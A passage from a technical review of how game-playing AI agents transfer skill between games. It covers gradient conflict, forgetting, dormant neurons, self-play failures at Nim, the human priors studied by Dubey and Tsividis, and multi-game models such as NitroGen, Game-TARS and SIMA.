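| The same, with PCGrad | −0.48 | −0.006 |

Yu and colleagues report that PCGrad produced an absolute improvement of more than 30% on one set of multi-task reinforcement learning problems. PCGrad changes only the gradients, so this is fairly direct evidence that interference between them was holding learning back. But *Recon* (2023) found that methods like PCGrad reduced the number of conflicts during training only slightly, and sometimes increased it. The two results are compatible, since removing a conflict from one update does not prevent one in the next. *Recon* instead finds the weights where conflict is worst and gives each task its own copy of them.

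Large language models seem to have much less of this problem. According to *PiKE* (2025), conflicts are common in multi-task vision networks and small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training, where the gradients of different tasks mostly agree or are close to independent. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds considerably more interference between tasks when language models learn from example answers than when they learn by reinforcement. Neither result shows that a small network learning Atari games from scratch by reinforcement would avoid these conflicts.

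### New training overwrites old skill

If the network learns the games one after the other, no joint step balances the two losses. In the example above, one step for B alone raises A's loss by about 0.1, and later training on B doesn't correct this. Over millions of steps, the network can lose its ability to play A altogether, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting makes it harder for a single system to build up skill over many games. It can also hurt performance on the new game if the first updates destroy weights that would have been useful there. A new output layer makes this more likely because it starts with random weights, so the gradients it first passes back are a poor guide for updating the layers beneath it.

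Sabatelli and Geurts came close to isolating this effect when they reset the output layer of trained networks and fine-tuned them on the same game. These networks ended up worse than ones trained from scratch, and a lack of shared structure can't explain why, because the source and target were identical.

Freezing the old weights, as progressive networks do, prevents forgetting completely, but the network has to grow with each new game. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a large grid of weights, W, and trains a small correction to it:

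adapted weights = W + α × B × A

Here α is a fixed scale, and B and A are two narrow matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, training adjusts only the 16,000 weights in B and A.

Pu and colleagues added such corrections in stages as their model learned a set of simulated control tasks, and froze weights they had already trained. The model performed nearly as well as agents trained on single tasks and needed about 28.5% less interaction with the tasks. However, it also stopped practicing tasks it had already mastered, so the saving doesn't measure how much forgetting the method prevented.

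A language model that adapts in context avoids this form of forgetting, since its weights don't change while it plays. Fine-tuning the model on a game would bring the risk back.

### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because the network may still play its old game well. One sign is a growing share of dormant neurons, the units of a network whose output stays close to zero:

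dormant ratio = dormant neurons in a layer / all neurons in that layer

In many common network designs, a neuron whose output is always zero also has a gradient of zero. Training then can't adjust the weights leading into it, so the network effectively loses that neuron.

When Pu and colleagues trained their starting model on eight Atari games together, it learned Pong and Hero steadily, but its performance in Seaquest and Chopper Command improved at first and then collapsed. Around the same time, the dormant ratio rose sharply and the values in the model's internal representation of the game grew out of control. The researchers think the simpler games dominated the updates and kept the model from learning what the harder games needed.

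They then tested changes to five aspects of the system, including the game labels and the part that processes images. The most effective change was a mixture of experts, which replaces one large block of the network with several smaller ones and uses only a few for each input. This lets different games use different weights. With the mixture of experts, the dormant ratio stayed lower and scores improved.

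The timing of the collapse doesn't prove that dormant neurons caused it. A mixture of experts also reduces gradient conflict, so its success fits either explanation. Because the model learned all eight games at once, the experiment doesn't test whether long training on one game makes a network worse at learning the next.

The small language models that ossified in Hernandez and colleagues' experiments are closer to such a test, and so are Pratt's networks from 1992. Pratt fixed the problem by rescaling the old weights, but those networks were tiny.

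### Learned patterns and the rule of Nim

An agent can also learn patterns that win games without learning the rule behind them. Nim is a good test because its complete solution is known. Players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, a player who leaves an even number of ones in every column can always win.

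The heaps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The first and last columns contain an odd number of ones, and the middle two an even number. Removing the whole heap of nine makes every column even, so it is a winning move. The rule of leaving every column even works for any number of heaps, and an agent that had learned it could play on a larger board with no further training.

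*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022; published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents by self-play on three board sizes and compared their judgements with the known solution. The last column shows how often the value network predicted the winner correctly.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Winner predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
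| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the predictions were no better than guesses, and the part of the network that suggests moves did little better than random choice. Even the five-heap agent made serious mistakes. In the opening position, it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. But when the heap of seven had shrunk to five, the only winning move was to take seven counters from the heap of nine, and the agent gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. It still had not found the right move after more than four million simulations.

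The rule for winning at Nim is difficult because it depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. A single counter can reverse the result, and hiding a small part of the board can remove all information about who is winning. In chess or Go, part of the board usually still gives some idea. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim, and the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program, gave 50.4% probability to a losing move. Search corrected the mistake almost immediately.

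Two control experiments on the five-heap board support this explanation. In the first, the researchers replaced the networks with lookup tables that store a separate entry for each position. The table for choosing moves was about twice as accurate as the network, so self-play produced usable information that the network failed to learn. But the tables were no better at predicting the winner. In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best strategy was to take one at a time and parity no longer mattered. The same kind of network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

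An agent trained by self-play may also have no need to learn the rule. Zhou and Riis describe a board with one heap of two counters and, say, 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, after which neither player has a real choice, so an agent can win every game by memorising one move. If another heap of one is added, that move loses and the player has to take just one counter from the larger heap, which the agent would not have learned from the original game.

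The study did not test transfer directly, since it used a separate agent for each board size and never moved a network from a small board to a larger one. The controls used only five heaps, so they don't fully explain the collapse at seven heaps. The networks were also small and of one type. The results don't show how a language model would play, since its training data may include the solution.

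*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) tested whether showing a network the previous position as well as the current one would help it play Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. The networks learned from a million positions labelled with the correct replies, rather than from self-play. In each example, the opponent had just moved from a position where the heap sizes, written in binary, had an even number of 1s in every column. Networks chose a correct reply about 8% of the time when they saw only the current position, and nearly 100% of the time when they also saw the previous one. With both positions, a network only had to find the heap that had changed and cancel out the effect on the columns.

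This was a single training run on one board size, and the network relied on the previous position being balanced, so the run doesn't show that the network could handle an arbitrary position or a larger board. Riis also describes a network that reads the heaps one at a time and keeps track of which columns are odd. That design would work for any number of heaps, but Riis proved only that such a network can exist and did not train one.

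## What people bring to a new game and what designers assume

People who open a new platform game can usually tell within seconds which figure they control and roughly where to take it. A network trained from scratch has to discover both by trial and error. In Blüml and colleagues' tests with altered Atari games, people with about half an hour of practice coped with changes that ruined the performance of agents with 39 days of practice. People may do better because they know more at the start, because they learn in a better way, or both. The cause matters because broader training could supply missing knowledge, but fixing a poor way of learning would require a new algorithm.

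### Shared design structure

Commercial games resemble one another because people design them for other people. They have similar controls and screen layouts. Pressing left moves the character left, and progress usually lies upwards or to the right. Games in the same genre also share conventions, such as keys that open doors, spikes that hurt, and coins that are worth collecting. Players also rely on knowledge from outside games, for example that things fall, walls block the way, and people and animals pursue goals. A programmer could easily break these conventions, for example by making spikes heal the player and keys deadly, but few people would enjoy learning such a game.

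Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that designers depend on this knowledge. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that all well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". Someone who has spent years handling objects is already prepared for a game about picking things up and avoiding falls. A network with random weights has to learn from the score alone that a pit is dangerous, and the designer may never have considered that part of the game's difficulty.

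If the argument is right, popular games are far from a neutral sample of possible tasks, because games that baffle most people attract few players. People would then have an advantage over an untrained network before play begins. In *AI Gamestore*, Ying, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2026) see this selection as useful because they want to measure human-like intelligence, and they propose doing so with "all conceivable human games". The selection is less useful for comparing learning algorithms.

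When *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) was published, people still tended to beat general game-playing programs at board games. The paper attributes this to people's ability to spot what a new game has in common with ones they know.

The argument applies less well to language models than to networks trained from scratch, because language models have read about keys, doors and spikes. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, NYU Tandon's summary of a paper by Togelius and colleagues, suggests that these models lack interactive experience because they train on text instead of sequences of game states and actions. Togelius and colleagues also predicted "almost certain failure" for a language model in a game it had not seen, but that prediction was out of date for some kinds of game by the end of 2026.

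### Hiding the visual clues

If people owe their advantage to the structure of a game's design, hiding that structure should slow them down but make little difference to an untrained network. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Players got no instructions. Forty people finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 action inputs. When the textures were changed so that nothing looked like a ladder, an enemy or a princess, another 40 people took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs.

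The game gives only one reward, at the very end, and A3C was too slow to finish it, so the researchers used a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds a bonus for reaching situations the network cannot yet predict. This algorithm needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

The main experiment used a larger game with a key, a door, ladders, spikes and an enemy. All its versions had the same underlying structure and the same shortest route to the door. The researchers recruited 120 new players for each version through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks.

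| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than 3.3 |
| Screen turned 90 degrees, so things fall sideways | about 3 | more than 3.3 |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
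| Objects drawn with misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so people had been using the pictures to work out the order of the task as well as its dangers. Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream in place of the enemy and spikes, slowed people down more than plain blocks did.

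Dubey and colleagues conclude that general knowledge matters more than knowing what a key or a spike does. By general knowledge they mean that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Their results support this only weakly, because some versions of the game combined two changes. Replacing the pictures with plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to the original game, and adding decoys to that version added another 3.4. Texturing the empty space added 2.9 minutes to the original game, and giving that version mismatched platforms added another 2.9. The four kinds of knowledge therefore seem to have mattered about equally.

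Those four delays add up to 11.7 minutes, which would bring the total time to 13.5 minutes, but players took 20 minutes when every clue was missing. People can apparently make up for one missing clue by using another. The true delay may be even longer, because the game had a 30-minute limit and many players gave up, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The researchers also compared their ranking with infant development. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They can't recognise objects quickly or tell a step from a cliff until about 18 months or later. This order matches the ranking by total time, but this could be a coincidence, because there are so few items and the versions build on each other.

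To test whether hiding the clues had simply made the screen more confusing for any player, Dubey and colleagues ran their algorithm on masked versions of the small game, since the large one was too hard for it. The algorithm did about as well without recognisable pictures, distinct objects or clear platforms, but it needed nearly twice as many inputs when matching platforms looked different. This fits the design of image networks, which apply the same detectors across the screen and so have a built-in tendency to treat similar things alike. The averages come from only five runs per version, all successful, so they could hide smaller differences.

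### Learning arcade games from plain blocks

Even without recognisable pictures, people learn far faster than a network trained from scratch. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues drew every object in 90 simple arcade games as a plain coloured block, and shuffled the colours for each player so that red, say, would not consistently mean danger. The 300 participants knew only that they could use the arrow keys and space bar, and that they should work out how each game worked. They generally finished within 1,000 actions, although each game had four to six levels with different layouts.

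The researchers compared people with Rainbow and with Double DQN, another improved version of DQN. They measured learning efficiency as

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who clears all five levels in 1,000 steps has an efficiency of 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, Double DQN took 250,000 steps to clear two of the five levels and never cleared a third. Counting only those 250,000 steps, its efficiency is 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower than that player's.

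Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow did no better on average. Most people finished within 1,000 actions, while both algorithms were still acting at random. People usually touched a deadly object only a few times in total, while Double DQN often touched one hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid it.

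Tsividis and colleagues then built an agent, EMPA, to see what would close the gap. EMPA works in a cycle:

1. It looks for rules that explain what has happened so far. The rules cover how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and how the game is won or lost.
2. It picks something informative to try, usually making two types of object touch for the first time.
3. It uses its best current rules as a simulator to plan a route to that experiment or to a win.

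The first step uses Bayes' rule:

P(rules | events) ∝ P(events | rules) × P(rules)

The agent starts by treating all sets of rules as equally likely, so the comparison depends only on how well each set predicts the events. Suppose a block moves one square to the right three times in a row. If it is a projectile flying right at that speed, the probability of this is 1. If it moves at random, staying still or going one square in any of four directions, the probability is (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. After three observations, the block is therefore 125 times more likely to be a projectile than to be moving at random. A network trained from scratch doesn't start with a list of possible rules to compare.

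EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people in about two-thirds of them. It sometimes explored more than people did because it didn't share their expectation that a game almost always has just one way to win.

The comparison with Double DQN is uneven, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to interpret an image. Its rules come from a restricted form of the language the games were written in. That still leaves more than 10³⁷ possible games with ten types of object, but EMPA begins with a very good idea of what kinds of rule to expect. Its success shows that such knowledge, combined with planning, is enough for human-like speed in these games, but it doesn't prove that people learn in the same way.

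EMPA's knowledge wasn't enough without planning. When the researchers replaced its planned experiments with partly random exploration, EMPA failed about as often as Double DQN, even though it still had the objects and the language for describing rules. A player pressing buttons at random seldom picks up a key, crosses a road and opens a door in the right order. Weakening the planner in other ways also made EMPA fail some games completely.

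A model of how a game works can also be used to pursue new goals. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2016 paper on human and machine learning, conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a different goal with little or no further learning. Tsividis and colleagues give the example of a child who decides to lose as quickly as possible. DQN learns the value of each action for one particular reward, so a new goal would make its estimates wrong.

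### First moves in unfamiliar board games

People can also use a game's written rules before making a move. In *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 121 board games, almost all new to the participants. The games are variations on noughts and crosses. Some have larger or oddly shaped boards, some let a player place two pieces on the opening turn, and in some the player who completes a row loses.

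In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. In another, 302 people played new games against each other, once each. The researchers tried to predict both the estimates and the moves with a simple model they call the Intuitive Gamer. It looks only one move ahead and scores each possible move as

score = progress towards own goal + obstruction of the opponent + closeness to the centre

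The model then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. In the simplest version of this rule, the chance of a move is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so three moves that score 3, 2 and 1 have chances of about 67%, 24% and 9%. To estimate how fair a game is, the model simulates about six games against itself.

This model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average estimates across the games. No model could be expected to explain more than about 82%, judging by how well half of the participants' answers predicted the other half's. Monte Carlo tree search accounted for 60% and random play for 48%. A version of the Intuitive Gamer that looked about five moves ahead accounted for 66%, so more calculation made the model less like the participants. The original Intuitive Gamer also best accounted for people's moves in 37 of 41 games, counting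 noughts and crosses as one of the 41.

People's quick estimates were fairly accurate too. For the 78 games in which Collins and colleagues could calculate or approximate the result of perfect play, that result accounted for 62% of the variation in people's judgements. A few rough ideas, such as extending one's own row and blocking the opponent's, evidently help a lot in a new game of this kind.

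The narrow range of games limits what can be concluded from these results. In all of them, players put pieces on empty squares and pay attention to rows, so anyone who has played noughts and crosses already knows much of what to do. The model fitted people's moves less well in some of the least typical games, including those in which completing a row loses. The results are about near transfer, and would probably differ for a game unlike any the players already knew.

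### Limits of human transfer

People's ease with new games doesn't mean that their skills transfer widely. Nineteenth-century schools taught Latin and mathematics partly in the belief that they strengthened the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, then estimated larger areas and other shapes. They improved much less on these than on the practised rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that transfer depends on the elements two tasks share.

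This theory explains why a player of one platform game learns the next one quickly, since designers reuse many elements. But it doesn't specify what counts as an element, which may depend on the learner. A person sees a paddle in both Pong and Breakout, but a network that works from pixels may not treat the two as the same.

Chess has been a popular test of far transfer because many people believe it teaches children to think. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of 24 studies in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016). Children who took chess lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on tests of mathematics, reading and general mental ability than children who did not. But almost none of the studies compared chess with another new and enjoyable activity, so the children might have gained as much from any extra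 attention. Sala and Gobet reviewed research on chess, music and working-memory training in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) and found that the benefits were small or absent in the better-designed studies.

Even within chess, skill depends on familiar positions. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in *Perception in Chess* (1973) that a master remembered positions from real games far better than a beginner did, but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. This loss resembles what happened to the game-playing agents when researchers changed a level's layout, although the master could presumably still have played sensible moves from the random positions.

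Human expectations can also cause something like negative transfer. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

People therefore seem to transfer skill mainly between similar tasks, as machines do. But people have many more earlier tasks to draw on, and game designers make sure that new games resemble some of them.

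### What a fair comparison has to equalise

How much faster people appear to learn than machines depends on what counts as their training. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours. The larger version of MuZero played each Atari game for about 93,000 hours. The two have roughly the same amount of total experience, but the person learns thousands of times faster if only time spent on the game itself counts.

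But the person can reuse the same 117,000 hours for every new game, whereas MuZero started again for each one. Someone who needs a new game learned quickly can reasonably ignore those hours, because the person has already lived them. A researcher who wants to know whether people have a better learning algorithm must account for them. Counting hours is not enough, because Tsividis and colleagues attribute people's starting assumptions to evolution and culture as well as development, and nobody can express evolution as hours of play.

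People needed about 3,000 inputs to finish Dubey and colleagues' small game, while a curiosity-based algorithm needed 4 million, about 1,300 times as many. The gap looks much smaller in Popular Science, which reports that such an algorithm may need 4 million inputs, or about 37 hours, to finish a game, while people usually work out new mechanics in under ten hours. Those times suggest that people are only about four times faster. If the 4 million figure comes from Dubey and colleagues' game, the comparable human time is less than a minute.

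People and AI agents should also get the same information. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of games whose rules and goals players must discover, gave both the same observations and kept the history of play visible to the human players. It counted only first attempts by people who had never seen the game. However, it recruited many of them from puzzle-solving communities and encouraged them to take their time and make notes on paper. This was a sensible way to confirm that people can solve the games, as it intended, but the scores do not show how well an average person would do. Ying and colleagues want to compare machines with people who have the same level of experience. Researchers can match experience with the game itself much more easily than experience gained before it.

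Physical demands can favour people or machines. *Considerations for comparing video-game AI agents with humans* points out that people can't match the precise timing of AI agents, so a machine may win a fast game without a better strategy. In Tsividis and colleagues' experiment, the games kept moving while people hesitated but paused for the algorithms, so the researchers measured play in actions rather than time.

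The imbalance in experience is partly reversed for language models, which are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, possibly including guides to the game in question. They can't have memorized the solution to an unpublished game, but like people, they have still learned the conventions it borrows from published games. Comparing a model's scores on the normal version and a plain-block version would show how much it relies on those conventions.

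### How much of the gap is prior knowledge

Dubey and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much visual knowledge contributes to people's advantage over fresh networks. In their larger game, hiding all the visual clues made people 11 times slower. If it slowed them as much in the small game, they would need about 33,000 inputs instead of 3,000. The algorithm's 4 million would still be about 120 times as many, or 240 times if hiding the clues also doubled the algorithm's total. Visual knowledge would then explain a factor of about 11 in the original 1,300. This estimate applies a slowdown measured in minutes in one game to inputs in another, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

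A better way of learning can't explain all of the remaining factor. Players in the fully masked game still knew that things fall, that the game had a goal and what the arrow keys do. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Prior knowledge therefore probably accounts for considerably more than a factor of 11.

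Dividing the whole gap into percentages would be misleading, because knowledge and ways of learning depend on each other. EMPA's planned experiments work only because it has knowledge of what kinds of rule are possible, and in many games that knowledge helped little when its exploration was partly random. DQN lacks both, so better starting weights would help it less if it still explored at random, and planning would help it less without knowledge of what to look for.

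To separate the effects of knowledge and learning method, researchers would need to vary each independently on the same games. Dubey and colleagues kept people from using their knowledge but tested their algorithm on a smaller game. Tsividis and colleagues changed the learning method while keeping the knowledge fixed, but they used plain blocks throughout, so they couldn't measure how much recognisable pictures would have helped. A fuller experiment would test people, planning agents and ordinary networks on both normal and masked versions of every game.

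A comparison of how fast people and networks learn a new game should include networks pretrained on other games with the same conventions. Pretraining changes a network's knowledge but not its learning algorithm. If a pretrained network learned the new game nearly as fast as people, its slowness without pretraining would have been mostly due to a lack of knowledge. If it still needed thousands of times more play than people, the algorithm would be the more likely cause, provided that pretraining had taught it the conventions.

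## Training one model on many games

Baxter's analysis suggests that training on many related tasks should help a learner find features useful in new ones. Since 2022, several teams have tried this with games, training one set of weights on dozens of games at first and on more than a thousand by 2025. This seems to help the models play games they weren't trained on. But most of the benefit comes from skills that many games require, such as moving around and fighting, and the test games were often similar to the training games.

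### A common format for screens and actions

A model trained on many games needs inputs and outputs that keep the same format from game to game. Screen images are fairly easy to standardize, because software can shrink them all to one size, but actions are harder. The model in *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) controls every game through a virtual gamepad, with 16 on/off buttons and four numbers for the positions of the two sticks. ByteDance's agent in *Game-TARS* (2025) uses a keyboard and mouse instead. It can move the mouse by a chosen distance, click a mouse button, or press one or more keys.

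Even when games share an action format, the same key can do different things. The "up" key may move a character in one game and tilt the camera in another, so a model that relies on key meanings from earlier games will often press the wrong key in a new one. To discourage this, Game-TARS randomly reassigned keys in some of the training data. If W normally means "move forward", an altered example might replace it with X and state in the written instructions that X moves the player forward. Game-TARS also multiplied recorded mouse movements by random factors, so the model had to infer the mouse's sensitivity from the effects of earlier movements.

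*IPR-1* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) replaced key presses with 256 codes learned from recorded play. The system groups actions by their effect on the screen, so jumping can have the same code in two games even if they use different buttons for it. A small table for each game converts the codes back into key presses.

### Learning from recordings, then from rewards

These models usually start by imitating recorded play, as AlphaStar did. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the player's action. Imitation doesn't need a score, which helps because few commercial games report progress in a form that software can read. But the recordings have to include the player's actions, and most gameplay videos show only the screen.

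To find out which buttons players pressed, Magne and colleagues used videos in which the player had added a small picture of a gamepad that lights up when a button is pressed. They trained a separate network to read these pictures, and it identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. They hid the pictures from NitroGen so that it couldn't read the button presses from them. After they removed stretches where the player did little, 40,000 of the original 71,000 hours remained, from more than 1,000 games. But fifteen of these games have over 1,000 hours each, so together they make up more than a third of the total.

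A model can also become good at predicting recorded actions without learning to play. In the Game-TARS recordings, over 90% of actions simply repeat the previous one, so a model can usually be right by doing the same thing again. The developers therefore gave repeated actions less weight in the loss:

loss = −(w₁ log P₁ + w₂ log P₂ + …), with w = (1/2)^(k−1)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the player's action at each step, and k is the number of consecutive steps, including the current one, on which the player has taken the same action. The first step of a long key press has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. A key held for ten steps therefore counts about twice as much as a single press instead of ten times as much. With this change, the model predicted fewer actions correctly overall (47% instead of 59%), but more on the steps where the action changed (39%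 instead of 12%). Its success rate in Minecraft fights rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

Some systems then use reinforcement learning, so that the model can improve on the people it imitated. In *IPR-1*, a model that handles images and text proposes eight short sequences of actions. A second network, the world model, predicts what each would lead to and how much reward, R, it would earn. The algorithm compares each prediction with the average for the group:

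advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

If three sequences have predicted rewards of 1, 2 and 6, their advantages are about −0.9, −0.5 and 1.4. Training makes the third more likely and the other two less likely.

Gamer, an agent described by Luo and colleagues, passed 34% and 48% of the milestones in two held-out side quests of the game Honkai: Star Rail after training on about 2,400 hours of recorded play. After further training, first on instructions and then with reinforcement learning, it passed 80% and 84%. Gamer had trained on other parts of the same game, so these results don't show transfer to a new one.

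### The first shared models

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single network that played Atari games, controlled a robot arm, captioned images and held conversations. Gato turned all its inputs and outputs into a single kind of sequence and learned to predict what came next. Pretraining on other tasks helped it learn some held-out tasks but not Boxing, the one held-out Atari game.

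In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained one model on recordings of 41 Atari games, then fine-tuned it on five others. The model predicts the next action from recent screens, earlier actions and a desired future score. Setting a high desired score makes it imitate the better play in its recordings. But Luo and colleagues point out that this method can't produce good play that the recordings don't contain.

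Both models showed that one set of weights could hold the skills for many games. This is a weaker result than transfer, because a network could in principle store each game's skills separately and learn nothing that helps with a new game.

### Gains on held-out games

NitroGen provides one of the fairest tests of whether training on many games helps a model learn a new one. Magne and colleagues left one game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of recorded play from that game. They compared it with a model of the same design trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computation. They ran this test on two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a roguelike with randomly generated levels viewed from above at an angle.

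| Held-out game | What was measured | Relative gain over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | Average across different amounts of target data | 10% |
| Action role-playing game | Average across different amounts of target data | 25% |
| Action role-playing game | Combat, with 30 hours of target data | 52% |
| Action role-playing game | Navigation, with 30 hours of target data | 25% |
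| Action role-playing game | Tasks specific to that game, with 30 hours of target data | 5% |

These are relative gains, so 52% could mean a rise in the success rate from 40% to about 61%, or from 4% to about 6%. The larger gains came in the game closer to the training data. Action role-playing games account for 35% of the hours in the collection, more than any other type, whereas the roguelike's visual style and rules are less common. Within the role-playing game, pretraining helped most with combat, which many other games also involve, and hardly at all with mechanics found only in that game.

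The comparison covers only two games and doesn't count the resources used for pretraining. NitroGen also played ten games without fine-tuning, but its training data may have included some of their levels, so those results are weaker evidence of transfer.

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games using a keyboard and mouse. To test transfer, the researchers trained versions of SIMA on all but one of their games and tested each on the game it had not seen. On average, these agents did nearly as well as agents trained only on that game. This is an impressive result for broad training, since the specialised agents had the advantage of practising on the test game. However, the tasks were short and basic, such as turning or climbing a ladder, and many 3D games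 require those skills.

SIMA 2, released in 2025, adds Google's Gemini language model and can follow longer instructions. DeepMind tested it on two games it had not trained on, ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, and found that it completed more tasks than the first SIMA. However, ASKA is fairly similar to Valheim, one of SIMA's training games, since both are survival games about Vikings. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training on many games, because the two agents differ in their language model as well as their game training. Comparing versions of SIMA 2 trained on different numbers of games would be a better test.

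Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training games. Their collection has 863 games for old consoles, 134 browser games and three modern commercial games. They held out 50 games, trained the system on increasingly large subsets of the rest, and tested it on the held-out games without further training. They measured how long it survived, how much of each game it explored, and how well it achieved the game's goals. All three scores rose with the number of training games, most steeply at the start.

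The researchers kept the mix of physics, controls and genres roughly the same in every subset, so the gains are unlikely to come from a change in the kinds of game. However, larger subsets may have included more games that closely resemble each held-out game. The amount of recorded play also grew with the number of games, so their effects are hard to separate.

Luo and colleagues also report a result from Game2Player, by Jiang and colleagues (2026), in which coding agents adapted web games into 568 training environments and other agents supplied 307 hours of play. Training on this play raised a model's average progress on a separate set of games from 30% to 53%. Comparing the model with itself before training is a fair test of whether game training helped. Like the earlier result, though, it doesn't show whether 307 hours of play from ten games would have done as well.

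### How far the skill travels

*Game-TARS* reports some of the most striking scores on unseen games, but its tests are weaker evidence of broad transfer than the scores suggest. The agent trained on about 20,000 hours of play and more than 500 billion tokens (pieces of text or image) in total. The developers then tested it on four web games, the shooter ViZDoom, and MiniWorld, a set of simple 3D navigation tasks. It beat first-time human players in two of the web games and outscored the general-purpose models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost every ViZDoom map.

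None of these games appeared in training, but shooting and racing games did, and one of the web games was a race. A model trained on many shooters has already learned to aim and dodge. The comparison with general-purpose models doesn't isolate transfer between games either, because Game-TARS also differs from those models in its design and its training with keyboard and mouse controls. The human scores came from as few as four players per game. The developers compared the best human score with the agent's best score from at least five runs, and they paused the game while the agent computed its next action.

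The paper's evidence on the effect of broader training comes from Minecraft, which was part of the training data. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding general images and text, along with recordings of agents doing other computer tasks, raised it to 72%. Play from other games probably helped, but adding it also made training longer, and the paper doesn't test whether the same amount of extra Minecraft play would have helped as much.

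A model trained on a single game can also do fairly well on a new game if the two are similar enough. In *GameWAM*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained only on Minecraft on VoxeLibre, another game with a similar world made of blocks. They mapped VoxeLibre's controls to Minecraft's by hand and gave the model no further training. The model tried each of six tasks 20 times.

| Task in VoxeLibre | Success rate |
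|---|---|
| Chop down a tree | 85% |
| Place a block | 80% |
| Mine stone | 70% |
| Kill a zombie | 60% |
| Mine iron ore | 50% |
| Kill a cow | 10% |

Overall, the model succeeded in 71 of 120 attempts. Twenty attempts per task leave a lot of uncertainty, but not enough to explain the difference between trees and cows. The success rate for trees is probably at least 62%, and the rate for cows at most about 32%. Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference. Cows may be harder because they wander off, while zombies walk towards the player, so the model has to chase a cow whose appearance and movements differ from those in Minecraft.

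This is near transfer, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model would do well in less similar games. They left out menus because the two games' menus differ so much. The experiment also has no baseline scores for the same six tasks in Minecraft, so readers can't tell how much skill the model lost when it switched games. The experiment is still useful because broad training can't explain the model's success. So when a broadly trained model does well on an unseen game, one or two closely related training games might have been enough.

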